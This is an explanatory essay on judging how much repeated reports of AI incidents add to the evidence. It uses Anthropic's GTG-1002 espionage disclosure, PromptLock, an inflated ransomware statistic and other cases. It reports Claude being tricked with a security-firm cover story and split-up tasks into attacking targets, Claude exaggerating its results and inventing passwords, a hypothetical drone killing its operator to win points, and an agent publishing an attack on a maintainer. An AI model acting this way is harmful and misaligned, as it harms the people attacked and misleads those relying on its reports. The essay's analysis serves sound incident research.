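The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent disabled a hospital's backups, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A report then appears that would be four times as likely if the agent had disabled them as if it had not. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

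If nine more reports appear and each is independent with the same likelihood ratio, the reader multiplies the odds by 4 nine more times. But if they come from websites that automatically republish everything the first outlet prints, they would have appeared after the first report whether or not the claim was true, so their ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

Most copies are in between, because editors usually do a little checking. If an editor would run 88% of true stories and 80% of false ones, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

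| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reports | 1 | 20% |
| One report | 4 | 50% |
| One report and nine pure copies | 4 | 50% |
| One report and nine lightly checked copies | 4 × 1.1⁹ ≈ 9.4 | 70% |
| Two independent reports | 4² = 16 | 80% |
| Ten independent reports | 4¹⁰ ≈ 1 million | 99.9996% |

A single independent report is therefore stronger evidence than nine lightly checked copies, and it would take about 15 such copies to match it. Even the 70% is probably too high, since it depends on the nine editors having checked different things. If they all phoned the same press officer and got the same answer, they made one check among them, and the probability is only about 52%.

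The figure in the last row is too high for real cases, since ten people who learned of an event separately could still all fall for the same hoax. But it is so far from the result for the copies that the exact numbers hardly matter.

Readers often don't know whether they are looking at copies. Suppose the nine later reports are equally likely to be all copies or all independent. Copiers always repeat the story, while an independent outlet would report it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If all nine outlets run the story, the probability that it is true rises from 50% to only about 53%. The increase is small because unanimous reporting suggests copying. Nine copiers would always run the story, while nine independent outlets would all report even a true event only about 13% of the time.

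### The effective number of sources

Statisticians have a related formula for estimates of a quantity, such as the number of records an agent deleted. Suppose there are *n* equally accurate estimates, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all the estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

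effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure the typical size of an error. If each estimate has variance *v*, the average of *n* correlated estimates has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent ones has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

For 34 estimates with a correlation of 0.9, the effective number of independent estimates is 34 / (1 + 33 × 0.9) = 34 / 30.7, or about 1.1. Adding more estimates at that correlation barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.9, which is also about 1.1. For the same 34 estimates, the effective number is about two at a correlation of 0.5 and about eight at 0.1.

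This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation between news stories about AI incidents, and it surely differs from one pair of stories to another. Many important claims, such as whether an agent acted without instructions, are also not quantities. The formula is useful mainly because it shows how quickly even moderate dependence reduces the value of a long list of reports.

### How shared errors reveal copying

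When outlets don't name their sources, shared mistakes can show that their reports aren't independent. If two reporters misspell a company's name in the same unusual way, one probably copied the other, or both used the same document. A shared correct spelling doesn't reveal this, because reporters working independently would also get the name right.

Computer scientists have turned this idea into a method for combining databases that contradict one another. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava calculate how likely two sources would be to share the correct and incorrect values they do, both if one copied from the other and if neither did. Suppose every source gets 20% of details wrong, each detail has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its details from the other source.

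| The two sources share | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The correct detail | 64% | 77% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same wrong detail | 0.4% | 16% | Multiplied by about 40 |

One shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a page of shared facts. Readers can therefore use corrections to trace copying. For example, the request rate in Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign was corrected, so any story that still gives the old figure probably derives from the first version.

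This method requires knowing the truth to recognize a shared error, but working out the truth from conflicting sources requires knowing which of them are copying. The solution in Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava's *Data Fusion* (2015) is for a program to start with a guess and then repeatedly re-estimate the copying, the true values and each source's accuracy until the answers stop changing. The program can also estimate who copied whom. A source is more likely to be the copier if the details it shares with another source differ greatly in accuracy from the rest of its own.

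*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) reports that copying is common among online databases, and that accounting for it can make answers combined from those databases significantly more accurate. News is also copied. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, which both spread across many sources.

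Copy detection would probably work less well on AI incidents than on databases, because two stories about an incident may share only a dozen checkable details, while two databases may share thousands of entries. Reporters can also easily make some of the same errors independently, such as giving the date of a post as the date of the event. And if two reporters separately interview the same mistaken engineer, their stories will contain the same error although neither copied the other. But whether they copied makes little difference to a reader who wants to know if the engineer was right, since both stories depend on one person.

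### Whether people discount repeated sources

Readers could give less weight to repeated claims, but experiments suggest that many don't. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 Americans invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, another read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one. Everyone also read one pessimistic article, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

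Citing four different experts raised agreement by 15 points over the group with one optimistic article. Citing one expert four times raised it by 13 points, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Most people could identify the experts afterward, so they hadn't just overlooked the names. The result was similar when students' essays replaced the news articles, and when the researchers asked about the sources before asking for an opinion.

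In another version, the researchers first asked participants which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose articles with different sources, and a third saw no difference. Even those who chose different sources were not significantly more persuaded by them. But this group was fairly small, and its ratings differed by about six points in the expected direction, so the experiment can't rule out that they gave somewhat less weight to agreement between articles that shared a source.

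People were much better at discounting repetition when the claim was simpler. When the articles were about whether a bear had been on a school campus, four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but one witness quoted four times raised it by only 4 points. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for things that are hard to know. If so, readers of AI incident reports may discount repeated claims that a customer's files disappeared, but not repeated claims about why an agent deleted them, even though the evidence for claims about causes is usually weaker.

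A weakness of the economics experiments is that participants had some reason not to treat the economists as fully independent, since four economists who forecast growth may all be using the same government statistics. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes a follow-up in which Saoirse Connor Desai's team reduced the illusion. They showed people social media posts about polling for an invented election. People gave more weight to independent sources, but only when the researchers strongly emphasized that the sources were independent.

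Other results are mixed. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims on an imitation social media site. For most of them, it made no difference whether the posts shared sources, but some found independent posts more convincing. The abstract of *Social influence and informational independence* also describes earlier findings as conflicting. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the 2019 study, a 2023 attempt recorded as failed. The entry doesn't show whether people in that attempt discounted the repeated source or were unmoved by any kind of agreement, so the failure is hard to interpret. It seems safe to conclude that many people give repetition too much weight, but not that everyone ignores where a claim came from.

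### Repetition by careful outlets

People who trust repeated claims may have a good reason. Yousif and colleagues point out that their participants could have assumed the writers had screened their sources. If four journalists choose to quote the same expert, perhaps that expert is the best one. Similarly, a newspaper with high standards may decline to run a story it doubts, so its decision to publish is some evidence for the story.

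This is correct, and it is why the lightly checked copies had a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1. A ratio of 1.5 or even 2 might suit an outlet with strict rules. But the ratio depends on what the outlet could check, and few reporters can examine an agent's logs. They can more easily confirm that a customer exists, that the post is genuine and that the company doesn't deny it. These checks protect well against a complete hoax, but they are much less useful for finding out whether an agent misread its instructions.

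Editors also choose stories because they are interesting. Suppose that false claims about agents tend to be more dramatic, and that an outlet would run 75% of them but only 60% of the true ones. Each copy then has a ratio of 0.8 (60/75), and readers should become less confident in the story as it spreads. Careful outlets presumably do better, but their reputation doesn't guarantee it. The INC's list included some of the most respected newspapers in the world. Massing writes in *Now They Tell Us* that many journalists knew intelligence analysts disagreed about the group's defectors, but few chose to report the dispute before the war.

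It is better to look for what the reporter checked than to give credit for the outlet's name. A reporter who has read the logs, found a second affected customer or persuaded the company to confirm the deletion has added new evidence that deserves its own grade. Replit's chief executive confirmed the SaaStr deletion two days after Lemkin's post, and that statement was stronger evidence than any number of articles about the post.

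## The Claude Code espionage report, from one disclosure to thirty-four reports

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports of the attack, but nearly everything the public knows about it comes from Anthropic. Someone probably misused Claude roughly as the company described. It is harder to tell how much of the work Claude did by itself and who the attackers were.

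### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on November 13 as a blog post and a 13-page report. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts and notifying affected organizations. It called the attackers GTG-1002 and assessed "with high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They tried to infiltrate roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

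Anthropic's full report explains how the attack worked. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, and a human operator started each campaign by entering a target. The framework split the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators pretended to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defenses. Claude then scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. It relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers use.

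Humans approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that humans made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made up data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

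### What the 34 reports add

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* includes Anthropic's own post among its 34 reports. The classification below covers a convenience sample of ten reports, three read in full and seven through extracts or summaries.

None of the ten shows independent access to evidence of the attack, such as a victim's logs or a government's findings. Two got more information from Anthropic by interviewing Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence. The Wall Street Journal learned from Anthropic that as many as four intrusions had succeeded, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the story. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports several important qualifications from Klein. Both interviews are useful, but Klein works for the company whose claims a reader would want to check.

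CyberScoop also quoted outside experts, as did Ars Technica and BleepingComputer. The experts could judge whether the story was plausible and what was missing from it, but they were relying on the same report as everyone else.

The five reports other than Anthropic's post mostly retell its disclosure. AI News' *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025) adds no new evidence, yet concludes that the campaign "proves" AI can find and exploit weaknesses autonomously in live operations. TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* is a summary, and tag24's story opens with the same text as AFP's wire story *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). The Register and The Record both kept close to Anthropic's wording, but The Record pointed out that Anthropic had not explained why it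 linked the group to Beijing.

The other 24 reports would probably not change this assessment much. Most of them attribute the story to Anthropic in their opening lines, and The Verge credits the Wall Street Journal in its opening line. The Washington Post's story is mainly about cuts to US government cyber defenses. Because dependent reports add little evidence, the whole list may be worth little more than Anthropic's disclosure alone.

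Some writers nevertheless treated repetition as confirmation. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) attributes its description of the attack to "both" Anthropic's report and the Wall Street Journal's reporting, although the Journal had interviewed Anthropic. Within two weeks, CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025) called the attack the "first widely verified case" of its kind. Because CYFIRMA is a security vendor, its readers might reasonably assume that someone outside Anthropic had verified the case.

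### Following the errors

Anthropic corrected a request rate in its original post, which helps to show who copied from that version. The post first claimed that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On November 14, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". If the actual rate was three requests per second, a claim of 3,000 per second would overstate it a thousandfold.

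The Cyber Express, one of the 34, opens with the wrong figure, perhaps because it published before the correction. Technology Magazine (2026) still had the wrong figure in its January issue. Smith's (2025) Fortune story, *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, has the correct wording because it quotes the corrected post, so correct wording doesn't make a story independent.

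A second set of errors has spread further into the reference works that security teams use. *AI-Powered Cyber Espionage* (2025), by the security vendor SOCRadar, dates the campaign from late 2022 to mid-2025. On those dates, the campaign began more than two years before Claude Code existed and ended before Anthropic detected it. SOCRadar also says that the campaign lasted 18 months, which doesn't fit its own dates, and that the attackers were after military and energy data and compromised more than 50 organizations. It could have had its own information, but it offers no evidence for any of this, and most of the rest of the page paraphrases Anthropic.

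Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a malware reference database run by the German research organization Fraunhofer, combines Anthropic's 30 targets with SOCRadar's 18 months and its military and energy data. It cites only those two sources. Another vendor's page, Strobes' *GTG 1002*, has the same description word for word. Malpedia credits the text to the MISP Project, which distributes threat information to security teams, so Strobes may have taken it from there too. An analyst checking SOCRadar's 18 months could find the figure in both places and think two other organizations had confirmed it.

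MITRE, a US nonprofit, also lists the campaign in ATT&CK, its widely used catalog of attackers' techniques. The entry covers more than two dozen techniques and cites one source for all of them, with a second source only for the general summary. The main source is almost certainly Anthropic's report, because the descriptions follow it closely, down to the "container registries, and logging infrastructure" that Claude tried to enter. Sorting Anthropic's claims by technique is useful to defenders, but it doesn't mean that MITRE investigated the attack.

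### From attempted to breached

CyberScoop's interview was the most informative in the sample, but its story opens by saying that the group used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations". Anthropic had described attempts on roughly 30 targets, a few of them successful, so CyberScoop misreported attempts as breaches and an approximate number as a minimum. AFP wrote that the attackers had manipulated Claude to "spy on and steal data from approximately 30 targets". Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) describes "intrusions against about 30 global organizations", then quotes Anthropic's sentence about attempts in the next paragraph.

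Some headlines also lost the distinction between attempted and successful attacks. The Register stated in its headline that only some attacks had succeeded. Briefly, which reposted part of the story, shortened the headline to *Chinese spies used Claude to break into critical orgs*, although its text kept the word "attempt". The AI Incident Database's summary mentions roughly 30 targets but omits how few of the attempts succeeded. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* makes the opposite error. It says that, according to Anthropic, the attack "was prevented", although some organizations lost data.

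Later coverage also exaggerated the automation. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) cites Anthropic for the first documented case of a "fully automated" cyberattack. But Anthropic had called Claude's mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and Klein told CyberScoop that the company did not describe the operation as "fully automatic or fully agentic" because it still needed a human operator.

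### The missing indicators

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as file hashes or network addresses, that let others check for the same intrusion. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that they could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. Another security specialist, who goes by djnn, wrote that the report "smells like bullshit", partly because so little of it could be verified. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one published a month earlier by the security firm Volexity, which included indicators for a different group with suspected links to China.

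Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to release them publicly. This is a reasonable way to protect likely victims, but it doesn't help outsiders verify the story, because no recipient appears to have announced a match. The usual reason for secrecy, that publication warns the attackers, is also fairly weak here, because Anthropic had already alerted them by banning their accounts two months earlier.

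Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked for prompts, code samples and failures, because outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often humans had stepped in. That evidence would be more useful for checking the claim of autonomy than a network address, which could confirm that someone broke into a company but not whether Claude or a person had chosen the next command.

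Other critics went further. Security researcher Daniel Card called the affair a marketing stunt. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, asked why models would give attackers 90% of what they wanted while other users got obstruction and hallucinations. His question partly misreads the 90% figure, which was Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. If four of 30 attempts succeeded, the attackers got into about 13% of their targets.

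Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic used the report to promote Claude for cyber defense, but inventing the attack would have meant lying to the authorities and organizations it says it notified.

### How much Claude did by itself

Anthropic applies the 80 to 90% figure to "tactical" work in its full report, but to the whole campaign in its blog post. It based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on activity patterns, but published no formula. The figure doesn't appear to be a simple share of time. In one of the report's two worked examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness while the operator spends two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spends five to twenty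 minutes. If Claude's shortest times are paired with the operator's shortest, and longest with longest, Claude's share of the time is about 95 to 97%. Anthropic may have counted more human work elsewhere in the campaign, or measured something other than time.

Anthropic could also see the operators' exchanges with Claude but not all the human work. It couldn't directly see people writing software without Claude's help or testing passwords on their own machines. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and was "human intensive". Counting this human work would lower Claude's share, perhaps by a lot.

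The operators also kept control of the main steps. After Claude had listed a target's systems, for example, it didn't start testing them until a human had reviewed the list. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work. An agent can still do a lot between such checks, and Klein estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. That estimate may be more useful than the percentage, though outsiders can't check it either.

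### Who the attackers were

Most of the public evidence for blaming China comes from Klein's interview with CyberScoop. He cited overlaps in infrastructure and behavior with earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and targets that matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was other evidence he couldn't share.

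The overlaps could be strong evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published them. The working hours suggest where the operators lived, or wanted people to think they lived, but not who paid them. According to the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "Let's remember who did what"), Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. The denial is weak evidence, because the ministry would presumably have issued it whether or not the accusation was true.

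Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, when they could build a private one. She suggested that they may have wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job and the spies expected their cover story to work for long enough. Anthropic has since reported that Russian spies used Claude too, which makes the choice look less strange, though Anthropic is also the source for the Chinese case.

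Anthropic has expressed varying certainty that the Chinese state sponsored the campaign. It presented this as a high-confidence assessment in its blog post, stated it as fact in the full report's summary, and referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September 2026. The variation may only be loose writing, but "suspected" better fits the public evidence.

### What later evidence confirms

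Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the way of working Anthropic documented in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In one case, Russian-linked spies automated much of a campaign against more than 20 organizations. In another, criminals stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic also says that publicly available attack frameworks now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 built.

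This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the new report. The company has evidently addressed its critics' main complaint for its newer cases, but those indicators don't verify the 2025 campaign.

Other organizations have published some evidence, but all of it is about other events. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own findings on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the Russian-linked group used to deliver malware. Before Anthropic's 2025 disclosure, Volexity and OpenAI had each reported that suspected China-linked hackers were using language models. Volexity was in nearly the opposite position to Anthropic, because it worked from the traces the attackers left and had to infer the use of AI from signs such as nonsensical decisions. New York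 University researchers had also used a ChatGPT model to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which had its own logs of the attack, showed that groups of agents can attack a real company's systems.

All of this makes Anthropic's account easier to believe, because it shows that such campaigns are possible and that several kinds of attacker have tried them, but it doesn't identify GTG-1002 or any of its victims. No victim or government appears to have publicly confirmed this campaign from its own evidence.

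### Grading the claims

Anthropic keeps the B it received for its other disclosures, though its record is slightly worse on Claude's hacking ability than on events. According to The Stack, Anthropic's then security chief claimed in 2024 that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting", but the model had apparently invented the bug in the example. The claim about autonomy therefore calls for extra care.

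| Claim | Originating source and access | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organizations | Anthropic, from the accounts and sessions | B2 | It had direct access and similar cases have followed, but no outsider has confirmed this one |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the work | Anthropic, which could not see all the human work | B3 | A high share is plausible between human approvals, but the method is unpublished |
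| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | Anthropic, from infrastructure, targets and behavior | B3 | The strongest evidence is private, and the public details fit other explanations |
| A few of the intrusions succeeded | Anthropic, from the sessions and its own investigation | B2 | It says it validated them, but no victim has come forward |

The last grade was the hardest to choose because Claude sometimes claimed successes it hadn't had, which makes its own report of a break-in weak evidence that one happened. The claim that a handful of intrusions succeeded still gets a 2, because Anthropic knew about this problem when it wrote that it had validated them. But it didn't explain how it validated them, and the Journal's "as many as four" suggests some doubt about the number, so the exact count gets a 3.

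If a victim found the intrusion from its own records and published logs that matched Anthropic's sessions, the first and last grades could rise to 1. Those logs might do little to support the other two claims, the autonomy figure and the attribution. To check the autonomy figure, an outside investigator would need the transcripts and some record of the operators' own work. A government finding based on evidence that didn't come from Anthropic would help the attribution most.

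## How claims change as they are repeated

Some writers reported GTG-1002's attempted break-ins as breaches, and other claims about AI have changed in similar ways. Demonstrations have been described as attacks, and a vendor's estimate as a university's finding. Reporters cause some of these changes, but in several well-documented cases the exaggeration began in the original source's summary, headline or speech. Readers who trace a claim back to its source therefore need to read beyond the summary.

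### A prototype becomes an attack

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. According to ESET (2025), PromptLock used a freely available OpenAI model to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

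PromptLock was a New York University research prototype that Md Raz and colleagues built for *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking where it came from. They left out some things real attackers need, such as ways to spread through a network, and the university described the prototype as non-functional outside the lab.

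On September 3, ESET added a note to the top of its post, acknowledging that PromptLock closely resembled the university's prototype. ESET said this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, but maintained that its findings "remain valid" and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a kind of program, but many readers would take it to mean a crime with a victim. PromptLock is a hazard and not an incident because it had no victim.

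Some of the corrections then exaggerated ESET's mistake. ESET had written in its original post that nobody had seen PromptLock in actual attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. Infosecurity Magazine reported this caveat at the time, so ESET didn't add it later. Yet iTnews wrote that ESET had judged the files to be "functional ransomware developed by malicious actors". Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* claimed that ESET thought it had found the ransomware "in the wild".

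That version was favorable to the researchers. Raz told iTnews that the episode showed such systems are "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts", but the experts had correctly guessed in August that it was probably a proof of concept.

ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), a security notice, kept ESET's caveat but introduced a technical error. It attributed the attack to "prompt injection techniques", which usually means hiding commands in material that someone else's model will read, as in the Copilot exploit. PromptLock's developers instead wrote instructions for a model they ran themselves. A security team relying on the notice could prepare for the wrong kind of attack.

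### A vendor's estimate becomes a university's finding

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that threat actors who used AI were responsible for 80.83% of recorded ransomware events. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the other two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

The paper labels eight ransomware groups as AI users and then counts every attack by those groups. Those attacks total 2,272, or 80.83% of the paper's 2,811 events. This method requires no evidence that AI played a part in any particular attack. If one member of a group once asked a chatbot to fix the English in a ransom note, all of the group's attacks could count. Some of these groups also rent their software to other criminals, who may work differently from one another.

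Some of the evidence for AI use was also poor. Siegel and colleagues counted all 314 of the group Akira's attacks in 2024 as using AI, but the web page they cite for Akira has the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, though both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that ran fixed code.

The paper also presents 2,811 as the total of all recorded ransomware events, but it is exactly the number of 2024 attacks that a later table gives for just ten groups. The paper counts eight of those groups as AI users. The other two, Play and Medusa, account for 539 of the attacks. The widely quoted percentage is therefore those eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks. The same table describes all ten groups as "AI-associated", which would make the percentage 100%.

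The wording became more definite before any reporter saw it. MIT Sloan then promoted the paper in an article whose original title appears in *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) assured readers that the number was based on real-world data, and TechRadar inverted it for the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*.

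| Where | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Siegel and colleagues, main text | "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" |
| Siegel and colleagues, summary | "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" |
| MIT Sloan's article, original title | "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence" |
| TechRadar, headline | "Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI" |
| Sivesind | "This statistic isn't theoretical" |

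Safe Security also became less prominent as the claim was repeated. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, mentioned the company in the text but credited only the school in the headline. Mugglehead attributed the paper's advice to "MIT" and called the university a global leader in cybersecurity research. Knowing that a security company helped produce the figure would have given readers more reason for caution. Critics cited by Techzine also pointed out that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board.

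Later in 2025, MIT Sloan took the paper down after security researchers ridiculed it. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticized Anthropic's espionage report, said that he monitored many of the groups and that the claim about their AI use was untrue. In TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". This position is sensible but hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

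None of this shows what the true share was. Criminals do use AI, and Anthropic's September 2026 report suggests they now use it much more. The 80% figure could be closer to the truth today than in 2024, but the paper still wouldn't be evidence for it.

### Survey answers become measurements

Semperis, another security vendor, published a similar number in October 2026. Its *Ransomware Risk Report* states that "84% of attacks weaponized AI in some way". CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* repeats the claim in its headline, but its first sentence more accurately describes the figure as 84% of surveyed victims.

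The difference matters because many victims were attacked more than once. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organizations that had experienced a successful attack, and that 69% of the organizations had experienced several within a year. Suppose every organization had suffered two attacks, and each attack had an independent 60% chance of involving AI. Then 84% of organizations would have encountered AI at least once (1 − 0.4² = 0.84), even though 40% of attacks did not involve it.

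Semperis also reports that only 40% of respondents were victims of "an AI-based ransomware attack". The 84% must therefore include much looser connections to AI, perhaps a phishing email that seemed to be AI-written. Victims usually can't see how an attacker prepared an email, so some of these answers are probably guesses.

Reporters sometimes describe survey results more carefully than the companies that commissioned them. Semperis' page lists threats against friends or family as occurring in 37% of attacks, while Pogorelec correctly wrote that they occurred at 37% of the organizations surveyed. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) claims that 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, used "say", which is more accurate because victims could confirm this only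 if they knew how the same attack would have gone without AI.

### A thought experiment becomes a test

An older story shows that even accurate quotation may not prevent errors. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator because orders to hold fire kept it from earning points. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, called this a "simulated test" in its online summary. News outlets around the world then reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in an Air Force simulation.

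The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said.

Reporters who checked the story against the society's summary would have found that it matched, because the distortion had happened earlier, when Hamilton described an imagined test as a real one. They could have caught it only by asking for evidence of the test, such as its date or the team that ran it. A thought experiment can show how a badly chosen scoring rule might go wrong, but not whether this has happened or how often it would.

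### A news report acquires invented quotations

In February 2026 an AI coding agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting program. A volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib closed the proposal, and a blog post attacking him appeared under the agent's name. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the dispute but soon retracted its story. Atherton notes that the story had presented AI-generated text as direct quotations from the maintainer. The AI Incident Database therefore has two entries, incident 1373 for the blog post and incident 1392 for the Ars Technica article.

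The retraction doesn't cast doubt on the blog post, which anyone could read. But invented quotations are particularly misleading for people who trace sources, because new quotations usually mean that a reporter has spoken to someone involved. A grader could easily have mistaken the invented quotations in the Ars Technica story for new evidence from the maintainer.

AI tools can make such mistakes on a much larger scale when people use them to get the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Broadcasters compete with these tools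 for audiences, so they had some interest in the result. The answers date from mid-2025, and current models may do considerably better.

AI summaries can also be right, but even a correct one isn't an independent source. The AI-generated text in the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) is correct that nobody had deployed PromptLock maliciously. Techzine and TechRadar both reported that Google's AI search summary contradicted the 80% ransomware claim, as if this were a further check. But Google's summary draws on web pages, so it may have been repeating the critics cited in the same articles.

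### People's posts become agents' posts

According to the AI Incident Database, the agent MJ Rathbun only "allegedly" published the post attacking the maintainer. The agent's operator later said anonymously that nobody had told it to write the post. The operator may be telling the truth, but had an obvious reason to blame the agent. The evidence that the post exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the agent acted on its own.

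The same problem affected many more posts on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. People soon began sharing screenshots that appeared to show agents discussing how to communicate without humans listening. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, looked into three of the most popular screenshots. Two were linked to accounts of people marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

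The three screenshots are a small sample, chosen because they were popular, so they don't show what share of Moltbook was fake. But readers had little way to tell which posts were. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI. Moltbook had also exposed agents' access tokens (AI Incident Database, incident 1364), so anyone with an agent's token could presumably have posted in its name.

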